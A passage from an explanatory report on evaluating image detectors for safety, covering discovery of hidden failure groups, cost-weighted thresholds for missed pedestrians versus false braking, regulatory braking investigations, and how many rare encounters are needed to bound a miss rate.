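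The collapsed lung case is the most worrying because the model did worse on the patients who most need a diagnosis, those whose collapsed lung is untreated and could kill them. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and 80 percent of the positive test cases already had one. A radiologist reviewing the model's misses noticed that many had no drain. After labeling the drains, the researchers found an AUC of 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. The model had apparently learned to look for the drain.

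Each method can miss groups. An expert cannot list a group that never came to mind, and labeling every possible group takes too long. An auditor may overlook a pattern, especially in a rare group with only one or two errors. Software can only separate groups that look different in the features it uses. In the researchers' tests, a simple clustering algorithm worked well for collapsed lungs: 17 percent of the cases in the cluster with many errors had a drain, compared with 84 percent in the cluster with few. On the limb X-rays, the two clusters had almost the same share of each known group, so the algorithm would not have helped find them.

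### How automatic slice discovery works

Newer software for this search, known as slice discovery, mostly follows the same steps. One widely used example is Domino, from 2022, and *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes an adapted version of it.

The software first turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar images have similar lists. Domino gets these from CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. It then sorts the images into groups, choosing the groups that make the following sum as large as possible:

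$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here $S_j$ is a group, $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ is its correct label and $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer. $\gamma$ sets how much the model's mistakes affect the grouping. At zero, the groups depend on appearance alone, and at high values they depend mainly on the kind of mistake the model made. The 2025 version drops $y_i$ so that it can also group unlabeled images, though someone must still label a sample from each group to learn its error rate.

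The evaluator then ranks the groups by error rate. Suppose a detector misses 5 percent of 10,000 pedestrians overall, but misses 36 of the 120 people in one group, or 30 percent. Someone looks through the pictures in that group and sees that most of the people are pushing bicycles. The evaluator tests the hypothesis that the detector often misses people pushing bicycles by scoring it on new images of them.

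### How well the methods do

Researchers usually test slice discovery on data whose weak groups they already know. A common score is precision at 10. For each known group, they take the discovered group that matches it best and count how many of the discovered group's ten most typical members belong to the known group.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) compares six methods, including its own, on four datasets of this kind. One contains bird photographs, and the model has trouble with land birds in front of water. The others contain faces, cats and dogs, and pairs of handwritten digits. The table gives precision at 10 for one type of model.

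| Method | Birds | Faces | Cats and dogs | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| k-means clustering | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

CB-SLICE does best or ties for best everywhere. But it works only on models that first predict concepts a person can understand, such as the size of a bird, and then derive the label from those concepts. Training such a model requires images labelled for every concept, and most detectors in cars are not built this way. The older methods work on any model but can miss known groups.

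A group can score well on its ten most typical images even when most of its images don't belong to a known weak group. On the birds, Domino scored 0.72 on this measure, but only 17 percent of all the images in its matching groups belonged to the known weak groups.

Scores also vary between papers. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists a perfect 1.00 for Domino on the same bird dataset. One likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues searched images from the training set, where land birds over water are rare, whereas they are common in the usual validation set. The lower scores are more relevant to safety work because dangerous groups tend to be rare.

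*GH-ESD* is the most relevant to driving because it searches for errors made by object detectors. A language model generates descriptions of situations that might cause errors, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. Some come from its general knowledge and others from captions of the test images. A second model, which takes both images and text, rates how well each object fits each description. The software keeps a description only if errors become more common as the fit gets closer.

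The Apple researchers built a test from more than 12,000 images, including street scenes from KITTI. Three experts studied the errors of four detectors and defined 21 weak groups, and annotators spent 1,500 hours labeling these and a similar set for another task. *GH-ESD* reached a precision at 10 of 0.73, against 0.63 for HiBug2, which tags each object with attributes and searches combinations of tags. *GH-ESD* was also easier to use because it proposed 102 groups, of which 74 percent matched a known one. HiBug2 proposed 3,666, of which 36 percent did.

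The search was easier than it would be on a real system because the researchers removed all errors outside the 21 groups from the test data. Suggestions from general knowledge alone scored 0.62, while those from the images alone scored 0.21, so much of the method's success comes from a language model's list of familiar difficulties. Such a list is less likely to turn up a failure that nobody expected.

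The groups can also help fix failures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained a detector with extra weight on images of bicycles partly hidden by people, and its average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Ordinary retraining on the bicycle images raised it only to 28.6.

Medical researchers have had more mixed results. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses software to estimate missing details, such as a patient's age or the quality of the image, and defines groups from them. Adding these groups to five training methods on three datasets raised accuracy on the worst group in 14 of 15 cases but lowered average accuracy in four.

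### Groups without meaning

Some clusters have many errors but no clear theme. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) grouped chest X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail each contained (*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*). Performance varied more between these clusters than between random ones, sometimes nearly twice as much. Neither visible features nor patient characteristics readily explained the difference. The researchers, who work at the medical imaging company AZmed, argue that embeddings tend to discard such technical differences because networks learn to ignore them. On a car, a dirty lens or heavy image compression might cause similar failures that an embedding-based search would miss.

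A group with an obvious theme can mislead too. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested how people interpret the output of slice discovery software. A description could fit most of the images in a group even though the model did badly on only some images of that kind, and people described the same group differently. It is therefore safer to have several people describe each group independently and to test every description on new images.

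The feature used to name a failure group may also only occur alongside the real cause of the failures. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of breast X-rays, tested for this by analyzing several features together. The model was more likely to miss an abnormality when the breast tissue was distorted, even after the researchers adjusted for age, race and breast density. Density and race had no significant link to misses. In driving, the same kind of analysis could show whether a detector misses people with umbrellas because of the umbrella or because of the rain.

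### False discoveries and absent groups

A search through many groups will find some that look bad by chance. Suppose a model errs on 5 percent of 1,000 cases, split at random into 50 groups of 20. There is a better than even chance that at least one group will have an error rate of 20 percent or more. With 3,666 candidate groups and the usual 5 percent significance level, about 180 would appear significant even if the model's true error rate were the same in every group.

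Statistical corrections for multiple comparisons reduce this problem. A simpler safeguard is to search half of the data for failure groups and measure those groups on the other half. Liu, Glocker and colleagues recommend treating every such finding as provisional until a large enough new sample confirms it. But an evaluator should not discard a small group just because its result is uncertain. If errors in the group could cause deaths, a few of them are reason enough to collect more cases.

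No search can find a group that the data do not contain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that analyzing errors may not reveal failures that are rare in the test set. If the Adelaide sample had included none of the six patients with abnormal bone, the audit would have missed that problem. The evaluator has to learn about absent groups from other sources, such as crash reports or people who work on the road.

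### From X-rays to road scenes

Error auditing is the easiest method to carry over to driving. Anyone can look through the people a detector missed and notice, for example, that many were standing behind vans. Reviewing every miss within the car's stopping distance would also be practical, since good detectors miss few clearly visible people at that range.

Clustering needs more adaptation for object detectors. A hip X-ray has one answer, but a detector may miss one person among dozens in a street image. In *GH-ESD*, a search for partly hidden faces had a precision at 10 of 0.80 when the software evaluated each face separately and 0.60 when it evaluated whole images. Each crop also has to include enough of the surroundings, because a tight crop around a half-hidden child may leave out the van in front of them.

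In video, 60 frames of the same missed person will form a tight cluster with a 100 percent miss rate, so the evaluator should check that each cluster includes several people in different places.

Software can fill in missing labels. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) does this on several driving datasets and then searches for groups on which the vision model performs poorly. The results are useful only if the generated labels are accurate enough, which is a particular concern for small or hidden people because the labeling model may also fail to recognize them.

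The search depends on knowing which cases the system got wrong. In Adelaide, surgery and follow-up revealed fractures that a reader could have missed. In a street scene, if annotators overlook a person and the system does too, the error isn't counted and never enters the search. Annotators can find some of these people by watching the video until the car gets closer, or by checking laser scans for unlabeled objects.

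The remedies also differ. A hospital can send patients with deformed hips to a radiologist and use the model for everyone else. A car company can keep its cars off unlit roads if the detector does badly there, but it cannot ensure that they never encounter a partly hidden child.

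## Setting a cost for each kind of error

Once an evaluator knows which people a detector misses, someone has to decide how many extra false alarms are worth accepting to find them. Accuracy isn't enough to decide this because it weights every error equally. If each kind of error has its own cost, an evaluator can compare two systems by the harm their errors are likely to do, and an engineer can work out the threshold at which a detector should report a person.

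### From share correct to expected cost

Suppose two models each classify 10,000 objects, 100 of which are people in the vehicle's path. Model A misses 20 of these people and raises 99 false alarms on the other 9,900 objects. Model B misses 5 people and raises 297 false alarms. Model A's accuracy is 98.81 percent and Model B's is 96.98 percent, even though Model A misses four times as many people.

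A cost matrix lists the cost of each combination of answer and truth. This one takes a false alarm as the unit and, for illustration, makes a miss 1,000 times as costly:

| | Person in the path | No person in the path |
|---|---|---|
| System reports a person | 0 | 1 |
| System reports no person | 1,000 | 0 |

The expected cost is the average cost per object:

$$\text{expected cost} = \frac{C_{\text{miss}} \times \text{misses} + C_{\text{false alarm}} \times \text{false alarms}}{\text{number of objects}}$$

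It is 2.01 for Model A and 0.53 for Model B, so B is nearly four times better.

Model B misses 15 fewer people and raises 198 more false alarms, so it is the better model if missing a person is more than 198/15, or 13.2, times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio is the break-even weight. Someone may be certain that a miss is more than 13.2 times as bad without knowing whether it is 500 or 5,000 times as bad.

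The break-even weight is only as reliable as the miss counts. The difference of 15 people has a rough 95 percent range of 6 to 24, so the weight could be anywhere from 8 to 33.

The break-even weight also depends on how common people are in the test. Suppose that on real roads only one object in 10,000 is a person in the path, and each model keeps its error rates from the test. Among a million objects, Model B still finds 15 more people, but it raises about 20,000 more false alarms, so the break-even weight is 1,333. An evaluator who counts a miss as 1,000 false alarms would choose B on the test set and A on the road. Test sets usually contain a far larger share of people than an average stretch of road, so evaluators should recalculate the weight with a realistic share.

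The matrix itself is easy to get wrong. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns against measuring its entries from different baselines. If a needless stop costs 1 because it delays the passengers and endangers the car behind, then a stop for a real person also costs 1, for the same reasons. The matrix above omits that cost. If a miss costs 1,000, the omission hardly matters, but if a miss costs 2, it lowers the threshold for stopping from 1/2 to 1/3.

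### The threshold that follows from the costs

Let *p* be the probability that an object is a person in the path. If the system treats it as a person, the expected cost is $(1-p) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$. If the system ignores it, the expected cost is $p \times C_{\text{miss}}$. Treating it as a person is the cheaper choice when

$$p \ge \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

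If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 1,000, the system should react when the probability of a hazard exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.001. It should therefore react even to an object that is 99.8 percent likely not to be a hazard. Elkan gives the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. Multiplying all the costs by the same number does not change the threshold, so only their ratio matters.

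Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, apply the same rule to YOLOv8x. The user chooses λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss, and the software keeps every box whose probability of being a real object is at least 1/(1+λ). They found that choosing the threshold with the best F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, is equivalent to a λ of about 1.8 with their method, while using the F2 score, which favors recall, is equivalent to about 6.2. A team that tunes a pedestrian detector for F1 in effect treats missing a person as less than twice as bad as a false alarm, probably without noticing.

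The formula requires a true probability, and a detector's confidence score usually isn't one. Among all the boxes with a confidence of 0.15, like the child's in the street example, the share that contain a person might be 5 percent or 40 percent. Taylor and colleagues trained a second model to convert the detector's outputs into probabilities, using 21,831 frames from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset. Its probabilities were off by 0.11 percentage points on average on other BDD100K images, but they were too low on foggy photographs from another dataset. With λ at 10 the cutoff is 9.1 percent, but 17 percent of the boxes near that cutoff were real, so the rule would discard some boxes it should keep.

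The probability that an object is a person also depends on where the system is used. Suppose a system learned its probabilities where 1 percent of candidate objects were people, and it gives an object a probability of 0.0005, half the threshold. Outside a school, where 5 percent of candidates might be people, the same object's probability should be about 0.0026, well above the threshold. Elkan derives the general formula for this adjustment, which assumes that people look the same in both places, and that other objects do too.

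Some engineers change the training data instead of the threshold. To build in a cost of 1 for a false alarm and 1,000 for a missed person, they keep only one in every 1,000 training examples that are not people, or give each one a thousandth of its usual weight. Elkan found that rebalancing the data this way has little effect on two older families of learning methods, and recommends training on the unaltered data and applying the costs afterward. This lets a team change the costs without retraining.

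A car that may have detected a person can ease off the accelerator instead of carrying on or braking hard. Suppose carrying on costs 1,000 if somebody is there and nothing if nobody is. Braking hard costs 20 if nobody is there and nothing if somebody is. Easing off costs 1 if nobody is there and an expected 100 if somebody is. The choice with the lowest expected cost is then to carry on when the probability of a person is below about 0.1 percent, ease off between 0.1 and 16 percent, and brake hard above that. A very low detection threshold is much more practical if the planner receives the probability and can respond gently when a person is unlikely to be there.

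Changing the confidence threshold doesn't help when the detector produces no box for a person. When Taylor and colleagues kept every box with a confidence of 0.001 or more, 11 to 18 percent of the labeled objects, which included vehicles, still had no matching box.

### The harm done by false alarms

A car that brakes for nothing can cause a rear-end crash. In April 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, stepped up an investigation of Honda CR-Vs and Accords from the 2017 to 2022 model years whose automatic braking had activated with nothing in the way. The agency had identified 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries that might be related. According to CBT News, the investigation involved about 3 million vehicles and 2,876 reports. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes another investigation, in which 475 reports about the Honda Insight and Passport included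 three alleged crashes.

A later CR-V, from 2023, was one of the cars that failed to brake for a mannequin in reflective strips. The systems may differ, but a system prone to false alarms is not necessarily good at finding people.

Driverless cars have the same problem. The vehicle behind one may be a motorcycle or a scooter, whose rider is a vulnerable road user, meaning someone without a vehicle's protection. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), which covers Cruise's robotaxis, counts 7,632 hard-braking events and 10 crashes to which the cars contributed. Four of the crashes injured a vulnerable road user. The agency counted every stop above a certain force, so not all of the braking was needless. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), hard braking by Zoox's robotaxis contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users,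 and three caused injuries. Both companies recalled their software.

Some false alarms are less harmful. In July 2026 the agency closed an investigation of 695,000 Teslas, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The agency found that the cars slowed unexpectedly, but that the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. Reports fell from 300 when the investigation opened to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, after Tesla updated the software.

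Fear of false alarms also shapes regulation and design. It led Uber to program a delay before braking in the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. A US rule adopted in 2024 requires automatic braking, including for pedestrians, on nearly all new cars from September 2029. NHTSA reaffirmed the rule with changes in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The rule includes two tests for false activation, in which the car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars. Carmakers objected that the required performance was too strict. In a petition quoted in Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024), their trade group wrote that meeting the standard "will induce new incremental rear-end collisions".

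Any such crashes have to be weighed against those the systems prevent. US police recorded nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes in 2019, according to NHTSA, so preventing 1 percent would mean about 22,000 fewer a year. The carmakers are partly right to object to very strict requirements, though, because each further reduction in misses tends to add more false alarms than the last.

In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate to September 2031 and asked for data on false braking and its risks (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). A safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The two sides disagree partly because there are no good public figures on how often false braking happens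 or injures someone.

### Where the costs come from

Engineers usually start with a hazard analysis, which lists what the system is meant to do, how each function could go wrong, and what would follow in each driving situation. ISO 26262, the international standard for failures of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, rates each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. These three ratings determine how rigorous the engineering must be, from ordinary quality control up to level D, the strictest.

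When a human is driving, the ratings can favor avoiding false alarms. The driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian, whereas a false alarm may stop the car too suddenly for the driver behind to react. A driverless car has no one to brake after a miss, so a matrix written for driver assistance will understate how serious a miss is.

A detector that misses a child between two vans may be working as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that come from a system's limits rather than from a fault. It requires developers to look for the conditions that trigger these hazards and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither standard sets a numerical cost for a miss or a false alarm.

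Injury scales can help set these costs. The U.S. Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $14.2 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* gives the lost quality of life from nonfatal injuries as fractions of that value: 0.047 for a moderate injury, 0.105 for serious, 0.266 for severe and 0.593 for critical.

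These fractions allow a rough estimate of the cost ratio. Cruise had four injury crashes in 7,632 hard stops, or about one per 1,900. If every false alarm that triggers a hard stop carried that risk of a moderate injury, its expected cost would be about $350. The cost of a miss depends on how often the car then hits the person, which is unknown, so the table uses several assumptions.

| Missed people who are hit | Typical injury | Cost of a miss | Ratio to a false alarm | Threshold |
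|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Severe | $378,000 | 1,080 | 0.0009 |
| 1 in 100 | Severe | $37,800 | 108 | 0.009 |
| 1 in 100 | Moderate | $6,700 | 19 | 0.05 |

The ratio varies by a factor of more than 50, but in every row it is above the break-even weight of 13.2 for the test set and below the 1,333 for the road with fewer people. Here, knowing how often people are in the path would help more in choosing between Models A and B than a better estimate of injury costs. The false-alarm figure is rough, since many false alarms don't cause braking and some of Cruise's hard stops were justified.

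The dollar value of a life cancels out of the ratio because both costs are fractions of it. It matters only when the matrix includes other kinds of cost, such as passengers' lost time.

### Scores that grade mistakes

Some researchers grade a mistake by how far apart the two classes are in a tree of categories. Norfolk and Norwich terriers are close together in the tree, so confusing them gets a small penalty, while confusing a person with a mailbox gets a large one. The tree supplies thousands of penalties without anyone setting each by hand. Ma and colleagues similarly give partial credit for labeling a child as an adult. But distance in a tree is a poor guide to danger, as the poisonous mushrooms and their edible lookalikes show. For driving, a small matrix of penalties written by hand is safer, with one row and one column for each group of classes that the planner treats differently.

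Evaluators can also build costs into familiar scores such as recall. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) tests software that predicts when a robot's navigation will fail, and reports how much of the total cost of failures comes from those the software catches. Suppose 90 minor failures cost 1 each and 10 collisions cost 10 each. Software that catches every minor failure but no collisions has a recall of 90 percent, but the failures it catches account for only 47 percent of the total cost.

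The strictest rule fails a whole image if the detector misses one person in it. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, use this rule to train a monitor that predicts when a version of the YOLOv8 detector has missed somebody. The detector found 64.3 percent of the people in 2,693 everyday photographs. They set the monitor to reject 5 percent of the photographs in which the detector had missed nobody. In the photographs the monitor accepted, the detector had found 84.5 percent of the people. The gain was smaller for pictures taken in rain, snow or fog, from 66.1 to 71.4 percent.

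The rule is simple, and a detector can't easily score well on it by finding only the people who are easy to detect. As a cost matrix, though, it assigns the same cost to missing ten people as to missing one, and no cost to false alarms. Crowded scenes nearly always fail. A detector that finds each person 90 percent of the time, independently, would pass 66 percent of images with four people and 12 percent of images with twenty. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be too coarse for some uses. The rule suits a car better if it applies only to people within the stopping distance, or if the cost of each miss depends on distance and speed.

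### Are the weights arbitrary?

A ratio of 1,000 looks arbitrary, since reasonable assumptions in the table above gave ratios from 19 to 1,080. A more serious objection may be that it can make a moral judgment look like arithmetic. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value children's lives at twice the adult rate when judging safety rules. It withdrew the policy in February 2026, citing legal problems and fairness, according to PolicyRisk (2026). Anyone who sets different costs for missing a child and missing an adult faces the same dispute.

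Evaluators who don't choose weights for misses and false alarms still apply them implicitly. Accuracy weights the two equally, and choosing the threshold by F1 assumes that a miss is about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. Very few people would defend either weighting when the miss is a child in the road.

It is more honest to report results for a range of weights, or to give the break-even weight and let readers decide whether their own weight is above or below it. Guidance from the U.S. Department of Transportation in 2013 similarly told analysts to repeat their calculations with a low value of $5.2 million per life and a high value of $12.9 million. If the ranking of two detectors holds across the whole range, the exact weight doesn't matter. If the ranking changes, the evaluator should explain which assumption changes it.

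A deeper objection is that adding up costs lets enough small harms outweigh a death. If missing a person counts 1,000 times as much as a needless slowdown, a system that misses one more person but avoids 1,001 needless slowdowns scores better. People who find that unacceptable can set a separate limit on misses and use the costs only to choose among systems that meet it.

Taylor and colleagues set such a limit with conformal risk control, a statistical method that picks the highest threshold at which the average share of missed objects stays within the limit. That share is measured on labeled images and raised slightly to allow for the small sample. With 100 images and a limit of 20 percent, the measured share has to be 19.2 percent or lower. New images then meet the limit on average, provided they come from the same conditions as the labeled ones. A threshold set on clear days missed 28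 to 36 percent of objects at night.

Meeting the 20 percent miss budget produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image in the fog, rain, snow and sand photographs, and 43 to 117 per image at night in BDD100K. No car could act on 117 false alarms per image, and false braking also injures people, so a limit on misses cannot be absolute. If a detector can meet the limit only with that many false alarms, the team needs a better detector or a lower speed at night. Taylor and colleagues plan to combine the two approaches by using the more cautious of the user's λ and the λ that the miss budget requires.

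Because an overall miss rate can hide a badly missed group, the limit should apply separately to each group that matters.

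## Collecting enough rare cases to measure them

A separate limit on how often a system may miss half-hidden children is useful only if the test includes enough of these children to check it. Ordinary test sets rarely do. For example, the night images that Li and colleagues used show only about 70 children in total, hidden or not. An evaluator has to work out how many cases are enough and then collect them on the road, on a test track or in a simulator.

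### Three hundred encounters

Suppose a detector encounters *n* people and misses none of them. Its true miss rate, *p*, could still be above zero, because a detector with that rate has a chance of $(1-p)^n$ of finding all of them. The 95 percent upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 percent therefore takes about 300 encounters without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. If the detector misses anyone, the evaluator needs more encounters to support the same claim:

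| Misses in the test | Encounters needed to show a rate under 1% | Encounters needed to show a rate under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 773 | 7,752 |

The evaluator should fix the number of encounters in advance. Someone who adds encounters after each miss until the result looks good enough will pass bad detectors more often than a 95 percent confidence level allows.

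A test that allows no misses also fails many good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, has a 22 percent chance of getting through 300 encounters without a miss. If the test has 773 encounters and allows three misses, the detector's chance of passing rises to 46 percent. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.1 percent passes the shorter test 74 percent of the time and the longer one 99 percent of the time.

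By the same formula, the detectors that found all 348 foreground pedestrians in Feifel and colleagues' evaluation could still have a miss rate of up to 0.9 percent.

### What counts as one encounter

A pedestrian who takes ten seconds to cross the road appears in 300 frames of video. The formula assumes independent encounters, but these frames are not independent because they show the same person in the same coat under the same streetlight. If the detector misses the pedestrian in one frame because of the coat, it will probably miss them in the next.

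Survey statisticians use a formula for this problem. If a test has *N* frames, with *m* frames from each crossing, and ρ is the correlation between errors in frames of the same crossing, the frames carry as much information as this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Ten crossings of 300 frames each give 3,000 frames. If the correlation between frames within each crossing is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 20 independent frames, and if it is 0.9, about 11. The safest choice is to count each crossing once.

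The evaluator then needs a rule for what counts as a miss. One reasonable rule is to count a miss if the detector has not reported the person steadily by the time the car reaches its stopping distance from them. Under this rule, losing the person for one frame is not a miss, but finding them only when it is too late to brake is.

Errors in different crossings can also share a cause. Liu and colleagues filmed three wheelchairs in a Montreal parking lot. Three hundred crossings filmed there would support a claim only about that lot and those wheelchairs. A claim about a city needs encounters from many streets, days and people.

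### From encounters to miles

Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked vehicle, close enough that the car has to brake, once in every 10,000 miles of city driving. Then 300 encounters take 3 million miles and 3,000 take 30 million. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would have one such encounter a day, so it would need about ten months to record 300 and eight years to record 3,000. If one in ten of these encounters happens after dark, the fleet would also need eight years to record the 300 night encounters required to show a miss rate under 1 percent at night.

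The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study that started from the US rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before the cars go on sale.

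*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) extends the argument to training. The rarer a dangerous event is, the smaller the share of driving data that contains information about it. A company that doubles its recordings mostly adds uneventful miles, so neither the detector nor its evaluator learns much more about the rare case.

One option is to count events that happen more often than deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a vehicle matches the human injury rate. Missed pedestrians are even more common than injuries because most are never hit. But an evaluator who counts misses must also explain how they lead to crashes.

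Fleets have also grown. Waymo announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver. That is enough to compare injury rates but not death rates, and the software changed many times over those miles. Perception is easier to retest than the rest of the car because engineers can run a new detector on old sensor recordings. A company that has collected 300 encounters can use them to test every later version, as long as nobody trains on them and the sensors stay the same.

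A third reply is to make the rare events less rare in the test. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues trained the simulated traffic around a car to create dangerous situations more often than real drivers do. They then corrected for this by weighting each result:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

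Here $m(x_i)$ is 1 if the car failed in situation $x_i$ and 0 if it did not, $p$ is how likely the situation is on real roads, and $q$ is how likely it is in the test. If the test makes a situation 1,000 times more common than it is on real roads, each failure in that situation counts as a thousandth of a failure. They found that this method cut the testing needed by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. The correction works only if $p$ is accurate, and $p$ is hard to measure for rare situations. An evaluator needs $p$ to combine miss rates for different situations into an overall risk, but not to measure a single miss rate, such as the one for half-hidden children.

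### Four places to find them

Each source of rare cases can answer some questions and not others.

| Source | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet recordings | How often the detector misses real people where the fleet drives | Anything about cases that the fleet never met or the search did not return |
| Corner-case datasets | Whether a detector fails on unusual objects | How common those objects are, or how the detector does with another camera |
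| Track tests with mannequins | Whether a production car brakes in a given situation | How it reacts to the variety of real people |
| Simulation | Which of thousands of combinations look dangerous | Whether a real camera would produce the same failure |

Engineers cannot watch every hour that a fleet records, so they search the recordings for signs of a rare case, such as hard braking, a driver taking over or a disagreement between two sensors. The choice of sign in this search, called mining, can distort the measured miss rate. Suppose a fleet records 1,000 half-hidden people and the detector misses 50. A search for hard braking might return 40 of the 50 missed people but only 100 of the 950 detected ones. The miss rate among the people returned would be 29 percent, compared with a true rate of 5 percent.

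Searching for rare cases with the detector being tested can make it look better than it is, because the search returns only scenes where the detector found something. A safer search uses information that doesn't depend on the detector's success, such as the locations of schools or a laser scan that shows a person-sized object beside a van. Annotators can then label everyone in the scenes it returns.

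Corner-case datasets save other teams the work of collecting rare cases. CODA (2022) contains 1,500 real driving scenes with an average of four unusual objects each, from more than 30 categories. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets had an average recall of no more than 12.8 percent on it. The scenes were chosen because they were unusual, so this figure doesn't measure how often a car would meet such an object. A public dataset can also end up in the training data of detectors later tested on it.

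Track tests let an evaluator repeat a rare event, change one thing at a time and test a car that people can buy. But repeating an event does not create new cases, so three hundred runs with one mannequin give a precise failure rate only for that mannequin.

### Two thousand simulations and two real runs

Simulation is the cheapest way to produce dangerous scenes, and its value depends on whether detectors fail in the simulator for the same reasons as on the road. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, compared the two settings at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They used a stop sign, which is easier to study than a pedestrian because it doesn't move.

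In the simulator, a car drove toward the sign at 48 km/h. The researchers combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four degrees of obstruction, from none to high, which gave 3⁵ × 4, or 972, scenarios. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and added trees, poles, graffiti and altered signs.

The software averaged the confidence scores of five sign detectors. The car passed if the average reached 0.75 before the car was within its stopping distance of 25.55 meters, and did not fall below 0.75 afterward. It passed in many scenarios. Among the weather conditions, fog and a low sun impaired detection most. Obstruction delayed detection even on a clear day.

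The researchers then drove a real car toward a stop sign twice, with a person standing partly in front of the sign. The table compares these runs with three of the simulated failures.

| Run | Speed (km/h) | Stopping distance (m) | Distance at which average confidence reached 0.75 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: parked ambulance partly hides the sign, clear day | 48 | 25.55 | 13.55 |
| Simulated: same ambulance, rain at night | 48 | 25.55 | about 12.5 |
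| Simulated: tree, heavy rain, fog and low sun | 48 | 25.55 | 19.55, then lost until about 8 |
| Real: person partly hides the sign | 16 | 6 | 28, then lost at 10 and regained at 7 |
| Real: person partly hides the sign | 40 | 19 | 13 |

In both kinds of test, the detectors found the sign late and sometimes lost it again. In the slower real run, average confidence fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was 10 meters away. A planner that had started to brake might have stopped braking.

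Two real runs can support only the claim that the types of failure seen in the simulator also happen on a road. Vassilev and colleagues go further and conclude that the real runs confirm the simulated findings, but neither run matched a simulated one in speed, and they tested an obstruction, not the fog and low sun that reduced performance most in the simulator. The researchers acknowledge that the simulator's images are not photorealistic, that its weather is simplified, and that its cameras don't blur at speed. The confidence threshold of 0.75 is also strict, and a car that acted on lower scores would have reacted sooner.

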